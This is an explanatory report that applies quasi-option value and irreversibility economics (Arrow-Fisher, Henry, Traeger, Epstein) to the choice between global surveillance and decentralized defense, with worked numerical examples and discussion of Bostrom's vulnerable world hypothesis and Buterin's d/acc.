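# Quasi-option value and irreversibility in the choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense

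## Two ways to secure a civilization, and the question of when to choose

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to learn before deciding whether to take an irreversible action. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, and Claude Henry reached the same result separately that year. The usual example is a landowner deciding whether to build on wilderness. Building destroys the wilderness for good, so the owner may gain by waiting to find out what it is worth, with the option to build later.

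A civilization may face a similar choice. Improving technology could one day give small groups or individuals the destructive power that only large states have had. One response is global surveillance, a centralized security order that can detect and stop dangerous acts by anyone, anywhere. Another is decentralized defense, a security order with many independent powers, protected by widely held defensive technology. Which is better depends largely on whether mature technology will favor attackers or defenders, and nobody knows that yet.

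### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to cause great harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it, at a given level of technology. The term comes from international relations, where it first concerned armies and territory. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces holding it. They were replying to critics who said the field had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) extends the term to individual pieces of knowledge, which may be more useful to attackers or to defenders.

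*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) renews the complaint about definitions. It lists several things the balance might describe, including stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability and difficulty, and concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. For the choice of a security order, this objection is partly right. Software and pathogens may well have different balances, and an average of the two would mean little. But the choice depends on the potential for great harm, and one domain in which such harm is easy to cause and hard to prevent would be enough to put a civilization in serious trouble. It therefore makes sense to read "offense dominates" as the claim that at least one such domain exists, and "defense dominates" as the claim that none does.

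The balance matters most at technological maturity, when a civilization has nearly every capability that the laws of physics allow. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that civilization will reach this stage as long as scientific and technological effort does not cease. A security order that is hard to leave has to cope with whatever arrives along the way, so its merits depend on that later balance as well as the present one.

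Today's offense-defense balance is a poor guide to the long-run balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, and finds that in both cases growing investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high. A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. That is 9 flaws when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and about one when p is 0.99. Someone who had seen only the rise from 9 to 25 would naturally expect further progress to help attackers, but it would eventually leave them with fewer usable flaws.

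Biology may not follow this curve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives attackers the advantage there, because cures take longer to develop than new pathogens and a pathogen copies itself while defenders are still working. It also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War program to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal without producing an impermeable shield. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It mentions one study in which offense currently has the edge in biosecurity, but warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up offense, sometimes with unpredictable effects on the balance. These judgments concern present or near-term technology, and they leave open whether measures such as universal air filtering and very fast vaccine production would later give defenders the advantage.

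Even very good forecasting of trends would leave some of the uncertainty in place. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin layer of inert oxide. Nobody there has seen a fire. The inhabitants could advance for a long time without suspecting that a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the sand, and that the heat would then break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once they understood the chemistry, anyone could start the fire. Nielsen's point is that a civilization may be this vulnerable without any sign of it. He also notes that physics alone does not determine how vulnerable a civilization is. Whether a given molecule sets off a pandemic, for example, depends partly on what existing immune systems can do against it. By the same reasoning, people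 will partly shape the mature balance, since investment in protection changes what an attacker can achieve.

### Global surveillance

The main published argument for taking global surveillance seriously is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and confiscation would have failed because glass is everywhere. Bostrom considers it luck that real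 atomic bombs instead need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and Bostrom gives it three features:

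- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

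Bostrom expects little from attempts to change people's motives, since even a very small number of people who still had destructive motives could do the damage. The remaining options are to close the gaps in policing and governance. Preventive policing means stopping an attack while somebody is still preparing it, and Bostrom calls an extreme version the High-tech Panopticon. In this scenario, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP.

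Policing of this kind would do little to restrain states. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, governments would have reason to use it however well they controlled their own citizens. And if one malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declined to monitor its population would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore sees a need for global governance, meaning the ability to reliably settle the most serious international coordination problems and hold states to the result. With both policing and global governance in place, he thinks, civilization could withstand most vulnerabilities and keep inventing.

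Bostrom claims that the possibility of a black ball gives a reason to build these capacities, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he finds it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not recommend building the capacities, and says of the case for and against such powers that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." Anyone who accepts his claim still has to weigh it against other considerations, above all the risk of tyranny.

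### Decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has proposed a different program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes it as speeding up technologies that improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to cause harm, and that do not give more power to a central authority. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He applies the idea to physical security, biology, computer security and the spread of information.

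His own example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media caught the two previous threats early, but this virus gets further. A day after scientists identify its sequence, owners of pocket air testers can update them to recognize it, and medical facilities anywhere should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. Because widespread air filtering has cut transmission, each case infects fewer than one other person on average as long as about 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over after two months. People's devices share readings using cryptography that limits what anyone can learn about the owners.

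Buterin discusses the wearable device from the High-tech Panopticon as an extreme case of seeking safety through control. He objects that central authority is often a source of the risk. He cites Covid, which may have come from research that major governments funded, and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognize as airborne. The Covid example is limited evidence, since the origin of the virus is in dispute and Buterin himself says only "may." The general point that a single authority's mistakes affect everyone under it does not depend on this example.

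Buterin thinks the safety of decentralization depends on the technology. Where offense has the advantage, he expects either catastrophe or a "protector" who offers safety and then keeps power permanently. He thinks democratic and decentralized institutions do best where defense is easy. The value of decentralized defense therefore depends heavily on the balance between offense and defense once the technology matures. The value of global surveillance depends on it less, because surveillance stops people before they act and restricts their freedom about as much whether or not an attack would have succeeded.

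Bostrom and Buterin also agree on more than the contrast suggests. As Nielsen observes, both want to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and neither has solved the problem of getting markets to do it. They disagree about what a civilization should rely on if protective technology falls short. Assadi reaches a similar choice in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, starting from the concern that competition could push the world toward a future almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage could in principle prevent this.

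### Choosing now or waiting

If a civilization builds global surveillance and mature technology turns out to favor defense, it will have given up privacy and political variety to prevent attacks that ordinary protection could have handled. It may also be unable to reverse the decision, since a system that can find anyone preparing an attack can also find anyone organizing to dismantle the system. Bostrom himself warns that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

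Now suppose a civilization commits to decentralized defense, and offense dominates. By the time this is clear, many people have dangerous capabilities and the knowledge to rebuild them. Officials can seize laboratories and machines, but they cannot make people forget how the machines work. A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Neither outcome is certain to be permanent. A surveillance regime could collapse, and Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close if someone invents an affordable protection against it. "Irreversible" here therefore covers both outcomes that cannot be undone and those that can be undone only with enough difficulty or risk of failure to affect the decision.

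The civilization can also wait, committing to neither order for now, while the world stays plural by default. It might then learn more about the balance before taking an irreversible step. This reasoning works well in the land example because the option to build is still there next year. In the security case, the option may not last, because dangerous capabilities can spread during the wait and a surveillance system, as Bostrom stresses, takes years to build and may come too late. The question is whether it is better to choose now or to wait and learn.

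The economics needed for an answer is well established, but its application to these two orders is not. Searches of preprints and the open web in late 2026 turned up no published work that makes the transfer. They did not cover law or the counter-terrorism literature, where one may exist. Several works come near it:

- Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model an irreversible technology about which society learns both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint today preserves the option of halting tomorrow.
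- *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) deals with the pace of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.
- Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why rival states race toward artificial general intelligence when standard theory predicts delay.
- Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now and to spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate it later.
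- *Metis AI* (2026) uses Arrow and Fisher's concept by name, but for individual tasks such as a very large automated trade.
- *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concerns human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive now and decide later whether its future is worth having. The objection is that the inhabitants of a dystopia would be the least able to make that decision.

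The definition of quasi-option value, the proof that it exists, and the conditions under which the prospect of learning favors holding back come from published economics. The treatment of global surveillance and decentralized defense as competing irreversible acts is original to this report. The numbers are also original to this report, and are illustrations rather than estimates. They cover the value of each order and four chances: that the balance becomes known during the wait, that surveillance becomes infeasible during the wait, that catastrophe strikes during the wait, and that people can later dismantle surveillance if they have built it.

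## Quasi-option value defined and derived

Cost-benefit analysis commonly replaces each unknown quantity with its average, so a project goes ahead if its average benefits exceed its average costs. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower a project's net benefits, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the project. Quasi-option value was their name for the extra advantage preservation has when the planner may learn more before the next decision.

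Claude Henry studied the same problem in two 1974 papers, *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. His central result, the irreversibility effect, is that a rational person who expects better information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in the laboratory with a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision. Their subjects responded to the prospect of information as the theory predicts.

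Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later clarified that the quantity Arrow and Fisher had found is a conditional value of information. It measures what the chance to learn is worth to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step, but it does not determine whether holding off was a good idea.

### The derivation in two periods

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a version with two periods and one tract of wild land. In each period the planner can develop the land or preserve it, and development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits of each choice in the first period but not in the second. Write D for the second-period benefit if the land is developed by then, and P for the benefit if it is still wild. E[ ] stands for an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The planner's prospects are then as follows:

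- **Develop now:** the first-period benefit of development, plus E[D]. The land stays developed whatever the planner learns.
- **Preserve now, and learn nothing before the second period:** the first-period benefit of preservation, plus the larger of E[D] and E[P]. The planner can still develop later, but has to go by the averages.
- **Preserve now, and learn D and P before the second period:** the first-period benefit of preservation, plus E[max(D, P)]. The planner sees both values and picks the larger.

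Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who preserves. The first-period benefits cancel, which leaves:

Quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This cannot be negative, because of Jensen's inequality. The expected value of a convex function of a random variable is at least as large as the function of the expected value (Fisher 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). Taking the larger of two numbers is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downward. The same conclusion follows without the theorem. In every possible outcome, the larger of D and P is at least as big as each of them, so its average is at least as big as both E[D] and E[P], and therefore at least as big as the larger of the two.

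The difference is zero if one choice is at least as good as the other in every outcome, since no news would then change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same in a more general model with many periods. The prospect of better information affects how much of a resource to use today only if some of the possible news would favor using more and some would favor using less.

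Learning adds nothing to the value of developing now, because there is no later decision for it to improve. The prospect of information therefore raises only the value of preserving. Some planners who would have developed will now hold back, but none who would have preserved will switch to developing.

The proof does not assume risk aversion. It compares averages, so it applies to a planner who is indifferent between a certain gain of 60 and a coin toss between 20 and 100. If the planner does dislike risk, the same proof works with benefits measured in utility instead of money.

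It does depend on two other assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann make benefits proportional to the amount of land developed, so the best choice is always all or nothing. They also assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not development goes ahead. They defend this second assumption by pointing out that people discover the medicinal value of a wild species through research, not by clearing its habitat. Without these assumptions, the prospect of learning does not always favor holding back, and can even favor acting sooner.

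Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the same quantity as a shadow tax on development, the amount that a planner who ignores future information should subtract from the value of developing to reach the right decision. Graham-Tomasi prefers to define quasi-option value as the tax because the tax is closely related to the irreversibility effect. When the choice is all-or-nothing, the tax equals the value of learning, but the two can differ when the planner can develop part of the land.

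Fisher and Hanemann were responding to an article by the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who seemed to deny that quasi-option value is always positive. They thought he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the first-period benefit of development is large enough, the planner should develop at once and forgo the chance to learn, even though that chance has some value.

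### An example with wild corn

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper includes a partly hypothetical example about a wild grass. A deliberate search high in the remote Sierra de Manantlán mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a perennial form of teosinte, the closest wild relative of corn. The plant is immune to several major corn viruses, and breeders might be able to use it to produce corn that regrows each year. If someone had cleared the area to plant a modern hybrid before the search, this opportunity would have been lost without anyone knowing it existed. The example is easiest to read as a decision in 1976, the year before the discovery.

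The calculation starts from simplified estimates of US supply and demand for corn, in which the supply curve begins at a price of about $1.97 per bushel. In the best case, a new species would lower that price to $1.25, a benefit of $6.82 billion. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preservation yields any future benefit and a 90 percent chance that development does, with a maximum of $7 billion for development. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and the option value is $0.328 billion.

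On average, then, developed land has about four times the future value of wild land. But a planner who waits can still develop in the second period and collect the $3.111 billion, so waiting gives up only the current benefit of development. According to Fisher and Hanemann, developing now is justified only if that benefit exceeds the current benefit of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop for any current advantage, however small.

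The figure depends on assumed probabilities, and measurements from real cases are scarce. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a handful. In Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improvements in water quality. To give up a year in which they could learn more, these people implicitly required compensation of over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements. These results differ too much to assume that quasi-option value is either negligible or decisive without working it out for the case at hand.

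### Global surveillance and decentralized defense in numbers

The same calculation works for the choice of a security order, with global surveillance in place of development. Suppose that offense and defense are equally likely to dominate at technological maturity. In arbitrary units, decentralized defense is worth 10 if offense dominates, because civilization is then in grave danger, and 100 if defense dominates, because people are then both safe and free. The value of surveillance depends less on which dominates, so for simplicity it is set at 60 in both cases.

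The example assumes for now that only surveillance is irreversible. A civilization that relies on decentralized defense can still choose surveillance later, so relying on it now amounts to waiting. This assumption favors waiting, because decentralized defense may also be irreversible, which would have the opposite effect. The example also favors waiting by assuming that the civilization is sure to learn the balance during the wait (m = 1), surveillance remains feasible (q = 0), no catastrophe strikes in the meantime (h = 0), nobody can dismantle surveillance later (φ = 0), and waiting itself causes no loss.

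Adopting surveillance now is worth 60. Never adopting it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Someone who had to choose between these two would narrowly prefer surveillance.

A civilization that waits and learns the balance can do better. If offense turns out to dominate, it adopts surveillance and gets 60. If defense dominates, it stays decentralized and gets 100, so the average is 80. If it waited without learning anything, it would have to decide by the averages, and its best option would be to adopt surveillance late, for 60. Quasi-option value is the difference between 80 and 60, or 20.

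Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how to build this into an ordinary cost-benefit test. The usual test looks at the net present value of the act, meaning its expected value minus the expected value of never doing it, with later gains and losses discounted to the present. Traeger's rule is to act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

The simple option value is the value of being able to act later even if no information arrives. The formula includes it because the usual test treats a refusal today as permanent, but a planner who turns down a good project today can still carry it out tomorrow and lose only what the delay takes away.

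In the example, the net present value of surveillance is 60 − 55 = 5. The simple option value is also 5, because a civilization that waits without learning anything can still choose surveillance and obtain 60 instead of 55. Quasi-option value is 20, so the two option values sum to 25. Since the net present value of 5 is less than 25, the civilization should wait, and it would lose the difference of 20 by adopting surveillance at once. Under the usual test, it would have adopted surveillance because 5 is greater than zero.

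Traeger also works through a case in which waiting can be worse than investing immediately. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so its net present value is 1. Postponing it by one period multiplies everything by a discount factor β, which is below one because later benefits count for less. The simple option value is then β and the quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is better only if their sum, 1.5β, is greater than the net present value of 1, which requires β to be above two-thirds. If β is lower than that, the planner should go ahead immediately, even though waiting one period would remove all the uncertainty.

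Adding 20 to the 80 calculated as the value of waiting would count the benefit of learning twice. The OECD's chapter makes the same point in general terms, quoting Freeman and colleagues that quasi-option value is not an additional kind of benefit alongside timber or scenery, and that someone who already plans each step around the information later steps could use has no reason to calculate it. The number is useful for correcting comparisons between surveillance and its permanent rejection that leave out the option of deciding later.

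### How the value changes with the stakes and the odds

The table varies one number at a time and keeps waiting free and learning certain.

| Case | Surveillance now | Never adopting surveillance | Waiting without learning | Waiting with learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 60 | 55 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Surveillance is worth 20 | 20 | 55 | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Surveillance is worth 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
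| Surveillance is worth 85 | 85 | 55 | 85 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Offense dominates with probability 0.9 | 60 | 19 | 60 | 64 | 4 |

Without information, a civilization would pick the order with the better average outcome and would sometimes be wrong. Quasi-option value is the average loss from those mistakes, which a civilization avoids by learning the balance first. It is largest when the two orders are nearly tied.

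In the base example, a civilization without information chooses surveillance. If defense dominates, which has probability 0.5, it loses 100 − 60 = 40 by this choice, so the average loss is 20. When surveillance is worth only 20, a civilization without information chooses decentralized defense. It then loses 20 − 10 = 10 if offense dominates, for an average loss of 5. When surveillance is worth 85, a civilization that wrongly adopts it loses 15, for an average loss of 7.5. When offense dominates with probability 0.9, wrongly adopting surveillance still loses 40, but this happens with probability 0.1, so the average loss is 4.

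For any value s of surveillance between 10 and 100, and any probability p that defense dominates, quasi-option value is the smaller of p × (100 − s) and (1 − p) × (s − 10). It peaks where the two expressions are equal, which is where surveillance and permanent decentralization have the same average value. With even odds, the peak is 22.5, at s = 55. With surveillance at 60, the peak is about 22.2, at p = 5/9. If surveillance were worth less than 10 or more than 100, one order would be better whatever the balance, so learning would be worthless.

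The finance literature has an equivalent formula. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows that quasi-option value equals the price of a call option (a right to buy) or a put option (a right to sell), whichever is cheaper. The graph of quasi-option value is shaped like a tent and peaks where it is most uncertain which way the decision will go.

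In this example, a worse catastrophe does not raise quasi-option value. If decentralized defense were worth −100 instead of 10 when offense dominates, quasi-option value would still be 20. Without information, the civilization would choose surveillance and avoid that outcome anyway, so learning adds no protection against it. A better good outcome does raise quasi-option value, which would be 25 if decentralized defense were worth 140 when defense dominates.

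For a civilization that leans toward surveillance, the relevant loss is the free and safe world it might give up unnecessarily. How terrible an offense-dominant world would be therefore does not strengthen the case for waiting in this calculation, as long as waiting is safe. If a catastrophe can strike during the wait, its size matters a great deal.

The case for waiting is strongest when the two options seem nearly tied. A civilization has little to learn from waiting if it is confident that offense will dominate, or if it regards surveillance as barely better than ruin. But a high quasi-option value only means that information would be valuable if it came, and people can be evenly divided for decades over a question that nobody is making progress on.

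### Similar concepts

Several other ideas have similar names or a similar spirit, and some of them would give different answers here.

Burton Weisbrod introduced option value, the oldest of these concepts, in 1964. People who do not know whether they will want a good in the future, such as a park they may never visit, may pay more to keep it available than the expected value of their visits. Graham-Tomasi recounts that later research traced this extra amount to risk aversion. It resembles an insurance premium and does not depend on anyone learning anything. Fisher notes that it can be positive or negative, whereas quasi-option value cannot fall below zero.

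Risk aversion would count in favor of surveillance over permanent decentralization in the base example, because a cautious civilization might prefer a certain 60 to a gamble between 10 and 100 even if the gamble had the higher average. It would not count against waiting, because a civilization that waits and learns ends up with either 60 or 100. Under the example's assumptions, it never does worse than it would by choosing surveillance now.

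The ordinary value of information is closer to quasi-option value and easily confused with it. Fisher and Hanemann define the ordinary value of information as the gain from being able to learn when the planner makes the best first-period choice both with and without that prospect. Quasi-option value instead assumes that the planner holds back in the first period. If acting at once is best either way, information is worth nothing to the planner, who will have acted before it arrives. Quasi-option value can still be positive, because it describes what the planner would have gained from learning after holding back. It is never smaller than the ordinary value of information.

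A third measure comes from *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), in which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm's chance to invest with a financial option. Their option value is the firm's highest expected payoff if it can invest now or later and learns in between, minus its highest expected payoff if it must invest now or never. Fisher argued that this was formally equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two generally differ, and Fisher accepted the correction. In Traeger's formulation, quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one postpones, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of postponing given that one will learn.

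Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory shows how the Dixit-Pindyck value differs from quasi-option value. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now and is equally likely to sell for 100 or 300 in every later period. The interest rate is 10 percent. Investing now has an expected net present value of 600. Waiting one period and then investing without learning the new price reduces this to 545. Waiting, learning the price and investing only if it has risen raises it to 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 773 − 600 = 173, and quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or 227 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

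The factory example also shows why Traeger's rule needs the simple option value. Adding the simple option value of 545 to the quasi-option value brings the right-hand side of the rule to 773, which exceeds the net present value of 600, so the firm should wait. Without the simple option value, the firm might invest at once, because quasi-option value alone is well below 600.

In the base example, the three measures all equal 20 because delay itself brings no gain or loss. They differ when surveillance is worth more or less if the civilization builds it now rather than later. Building early might protect people in the meantime, or it might mean buying expensive equipment that will soon be cheap. The first column of the next table gives the net effect of building early, and everything else is as in the base example.

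| Effect of building early | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Ordinary value of information | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 20 | 20 | 25 | Wait |
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Wait |
| +10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Wait |
| +30 | 35 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Surveillance now |

Quasi-option value is 20 in every row because it is calculated on the assumption that the civilization waits. Under Traeger's rule, net present value must exceed 25 in every row to justify immediate adoption, and only the value of 35 does. If early surveillance brings an extra 30, the civilization should therefore adopt it immediately, even though it gives up a chance to learn worth 20.

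Hanemann's claim that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information holds in the row with −10, where the value of information is 20 by Fisher and Hanemann's definition. The 2015 finance paper says the claim is wrong, but it equates the value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value, which can be larger than quasi-option value and is 5 larger here. That 5 comes from being able to build surveillance later at a lower cost, which a civilization could do without any new information.

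Usage of these terms varies, so readers need the formula as well as the name to know which value is meant. The OECD's chapter, for example, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. This equals the Dixit-Pindyck value when waiting is the best choice.

Quasi-option value is also related to the precautionary principle, and the OECD's chapter introduces it as a more formal notion of precaution. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a potentially harmful act. Arrow and Fisher instead write, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way." A large enough benefit can therefore justify an irreversible act, as in the last row of the table.

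Quasi-option value is also zero when there is no prospect of learning, however grave the possible harm. According to the OECD's chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A strong precautionary principle would still forbid the act because of the possible harm.

Another problem with the precautionary principle is that it can support either side in the choice between security orders. Global surveillance might lead to permanent tyranny, so caution seems to require holding off. But under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to security, that reasoning could favor building surveillance before anyone knows whether offense will dominate. Quasi-option value gives a more definite answer, but only once someone has specified which act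 is hard to undo, what people will learn by waiting, and what each outcome is worth.

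## When the prospect of learning does not favor holding back

The 1974 result assumes that the choice is all or nothing and that the planner learns just as much whether or not the irreversible act goes ahead. Both assumptions may fail when a civilization chooses a security order. It could build surveillance in only some places or industries, and it may learn some of what it needs to know only as people spread dangerous technology or try to guard against it.

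### Intermediate levels of surveillance

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied a planner who chooses a level of some activity, receives a signal about the state of the world, and then chooses again. He compared the best first choice under more and less informative signals, keeping the planner's initial beliefs the same. If the first choice is all or nothing and acting also settles the second choice, the 1974 result holds for any improvement in the signal.

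For intermediate levels, Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of the first choice, meaning how much the planner's future prospects change if the first-period level rises slightly. This depends on what the planner will believe after the signal. The shape of its graph against those later beliefs determines the effect of learning:

- If the graph is concave (it never bends upward), better information lowers the best first-period level.
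- If the graph is convex (it never bends downward), better information raises it.
- If the graph is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signal.

The reason is that better information moves later beliefs closer to certainty, in one direction or the other, while their average stays at the initial belief. This wider spread lowers the average of a concave function of beliefs and raises the average of a convex one.

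A constructed example illustrates the condition. Suppose a civilization can choose any level of surveillance from 0 to 1. Offense and defense are equally likely to dominate, and the ideal final level is 1 if offense dominates and 0 if defense does. The final loss is half the square of the distance between the final level and the ideal. Each unit of surveillance built in the first period brings a small early benefit. The civilization can add surveillance in the second period but cannot remove any.

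Suppose the first-period level of surveillance is 0.4. If the civilization learns nothing, it will raise the level to 0.5 later anyway, so building slightly more now makes no difference to the final outcome. If it learns the balance, there is an even chance that it will want no surveillance but be unable to go below 0.4. Building slightly more then lowers the payoff by 0.4 per unit with probability 0.5, or 0.2 on average. Learning therefore makes early surveillance less attractive, as Epstein's condition predicts when the marginal value is concave in beliefs.

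The results change if the civilization can dismantle surveillance at a cost of 0.3 per unit. The table gives the best first-period level in each case.

| Early benefit per unit | Dismantling | Best level without learning | Best level with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Costs 0.3 per unit | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | Costs 0.3 per unit | 0.7 | 1 |

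In the last row, the prospect of learning favors building more. Each unit yields 0.2 early on. A civilization that will learn the balance expects to remove the unit half the time, losing 0.3 when it does, or 0.15 on average. It therefore gains by building everything at once. A civilization that will learn nothing stops at 0.7, because it will never know whether it should dismantle the system.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, also found that learning can push either way when reversal has a fixed cost per unit. But his theorem reverses the directions, so that learning raises small initial commitments and lowers large ones. This appears to be a mistake. In his proof, he examines how the marginal value curves as the commitment grows, whereas Epstein's condition concerns how it curves as beliefs change. The third and fourth rows of the table also contradict the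 theorem.

How much this matters depends on whether partial surveillance is a real option. Bostrom's argument for global surveillance is that a single unmonitored country could endanger all the others, which makes the final step close to all or nothing. The earlier steps are not all or nothing, so the 1974 result is less reliable for them, especially if people could reverse them with moderate effort.

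### Dangers that accumulate

In the surveillance example, the early surveillance level matters later only because it limits what the civilization can choose. The effect of learning is harder to predict when the early choice also changes later welfare directly. In Epstein's example, a person divides wealth between consumption and savings over three periods, and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Better information is a reason to save more now, so that there is more to invest once the return is clearer. But it also improves the person's prospects, which is a reason to worry less about the future and spend more now. In Epstein's model, better information increases saving now if relative risk aversion (a standard measure of dislike of proportional risks) is below 1, reduces it if risk aversion is above 1, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 1.

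Greenhouse gases raise a similar difficulty because today's emissions add to a stock that does damage later. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect and adapted an empirical model of warming to include uncertainty, learning and irreversibility. They found that, for most parameter values, current abatement should be lower if better information about damages may arrive than if it cannot. This is the opposite of what a simple reading of Arrow and Fisher suggests.

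In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out what determines whether the prospect of learning favors holding back. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. Researchers report on its toxicity between the two periods. The damage occurs in the second period and is proportional to total exposure, which is second-period consumption plus the fraction of first-period consumption that is still harmful.

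The answer depends on two properties of the second-period utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them want to save against it. If the risk is small, or if the toxicity has only two possible values, better information lowers first-period consumption for certain only when

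P ≥ 2A.

The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. Better information will let them match later consumption to the danger, and so consume more on average. This makes them feel richer and consume more now. How much more depends on their risk aversion. But their later exposure will also vary more, because they will consume a lot after good news and very little after bad news. Prudent people prepare for that variability by consuming less now.

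The condition P ≥ 2A is demanding. With constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, absolute risk aversion A is γ/w and absolute prudence P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition holds only if γ is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report that econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. They also prove that only utility functions in which risk tolerance changes linearly with wealth can guarantee that the prospect of learning favors holding back for every possible risk.

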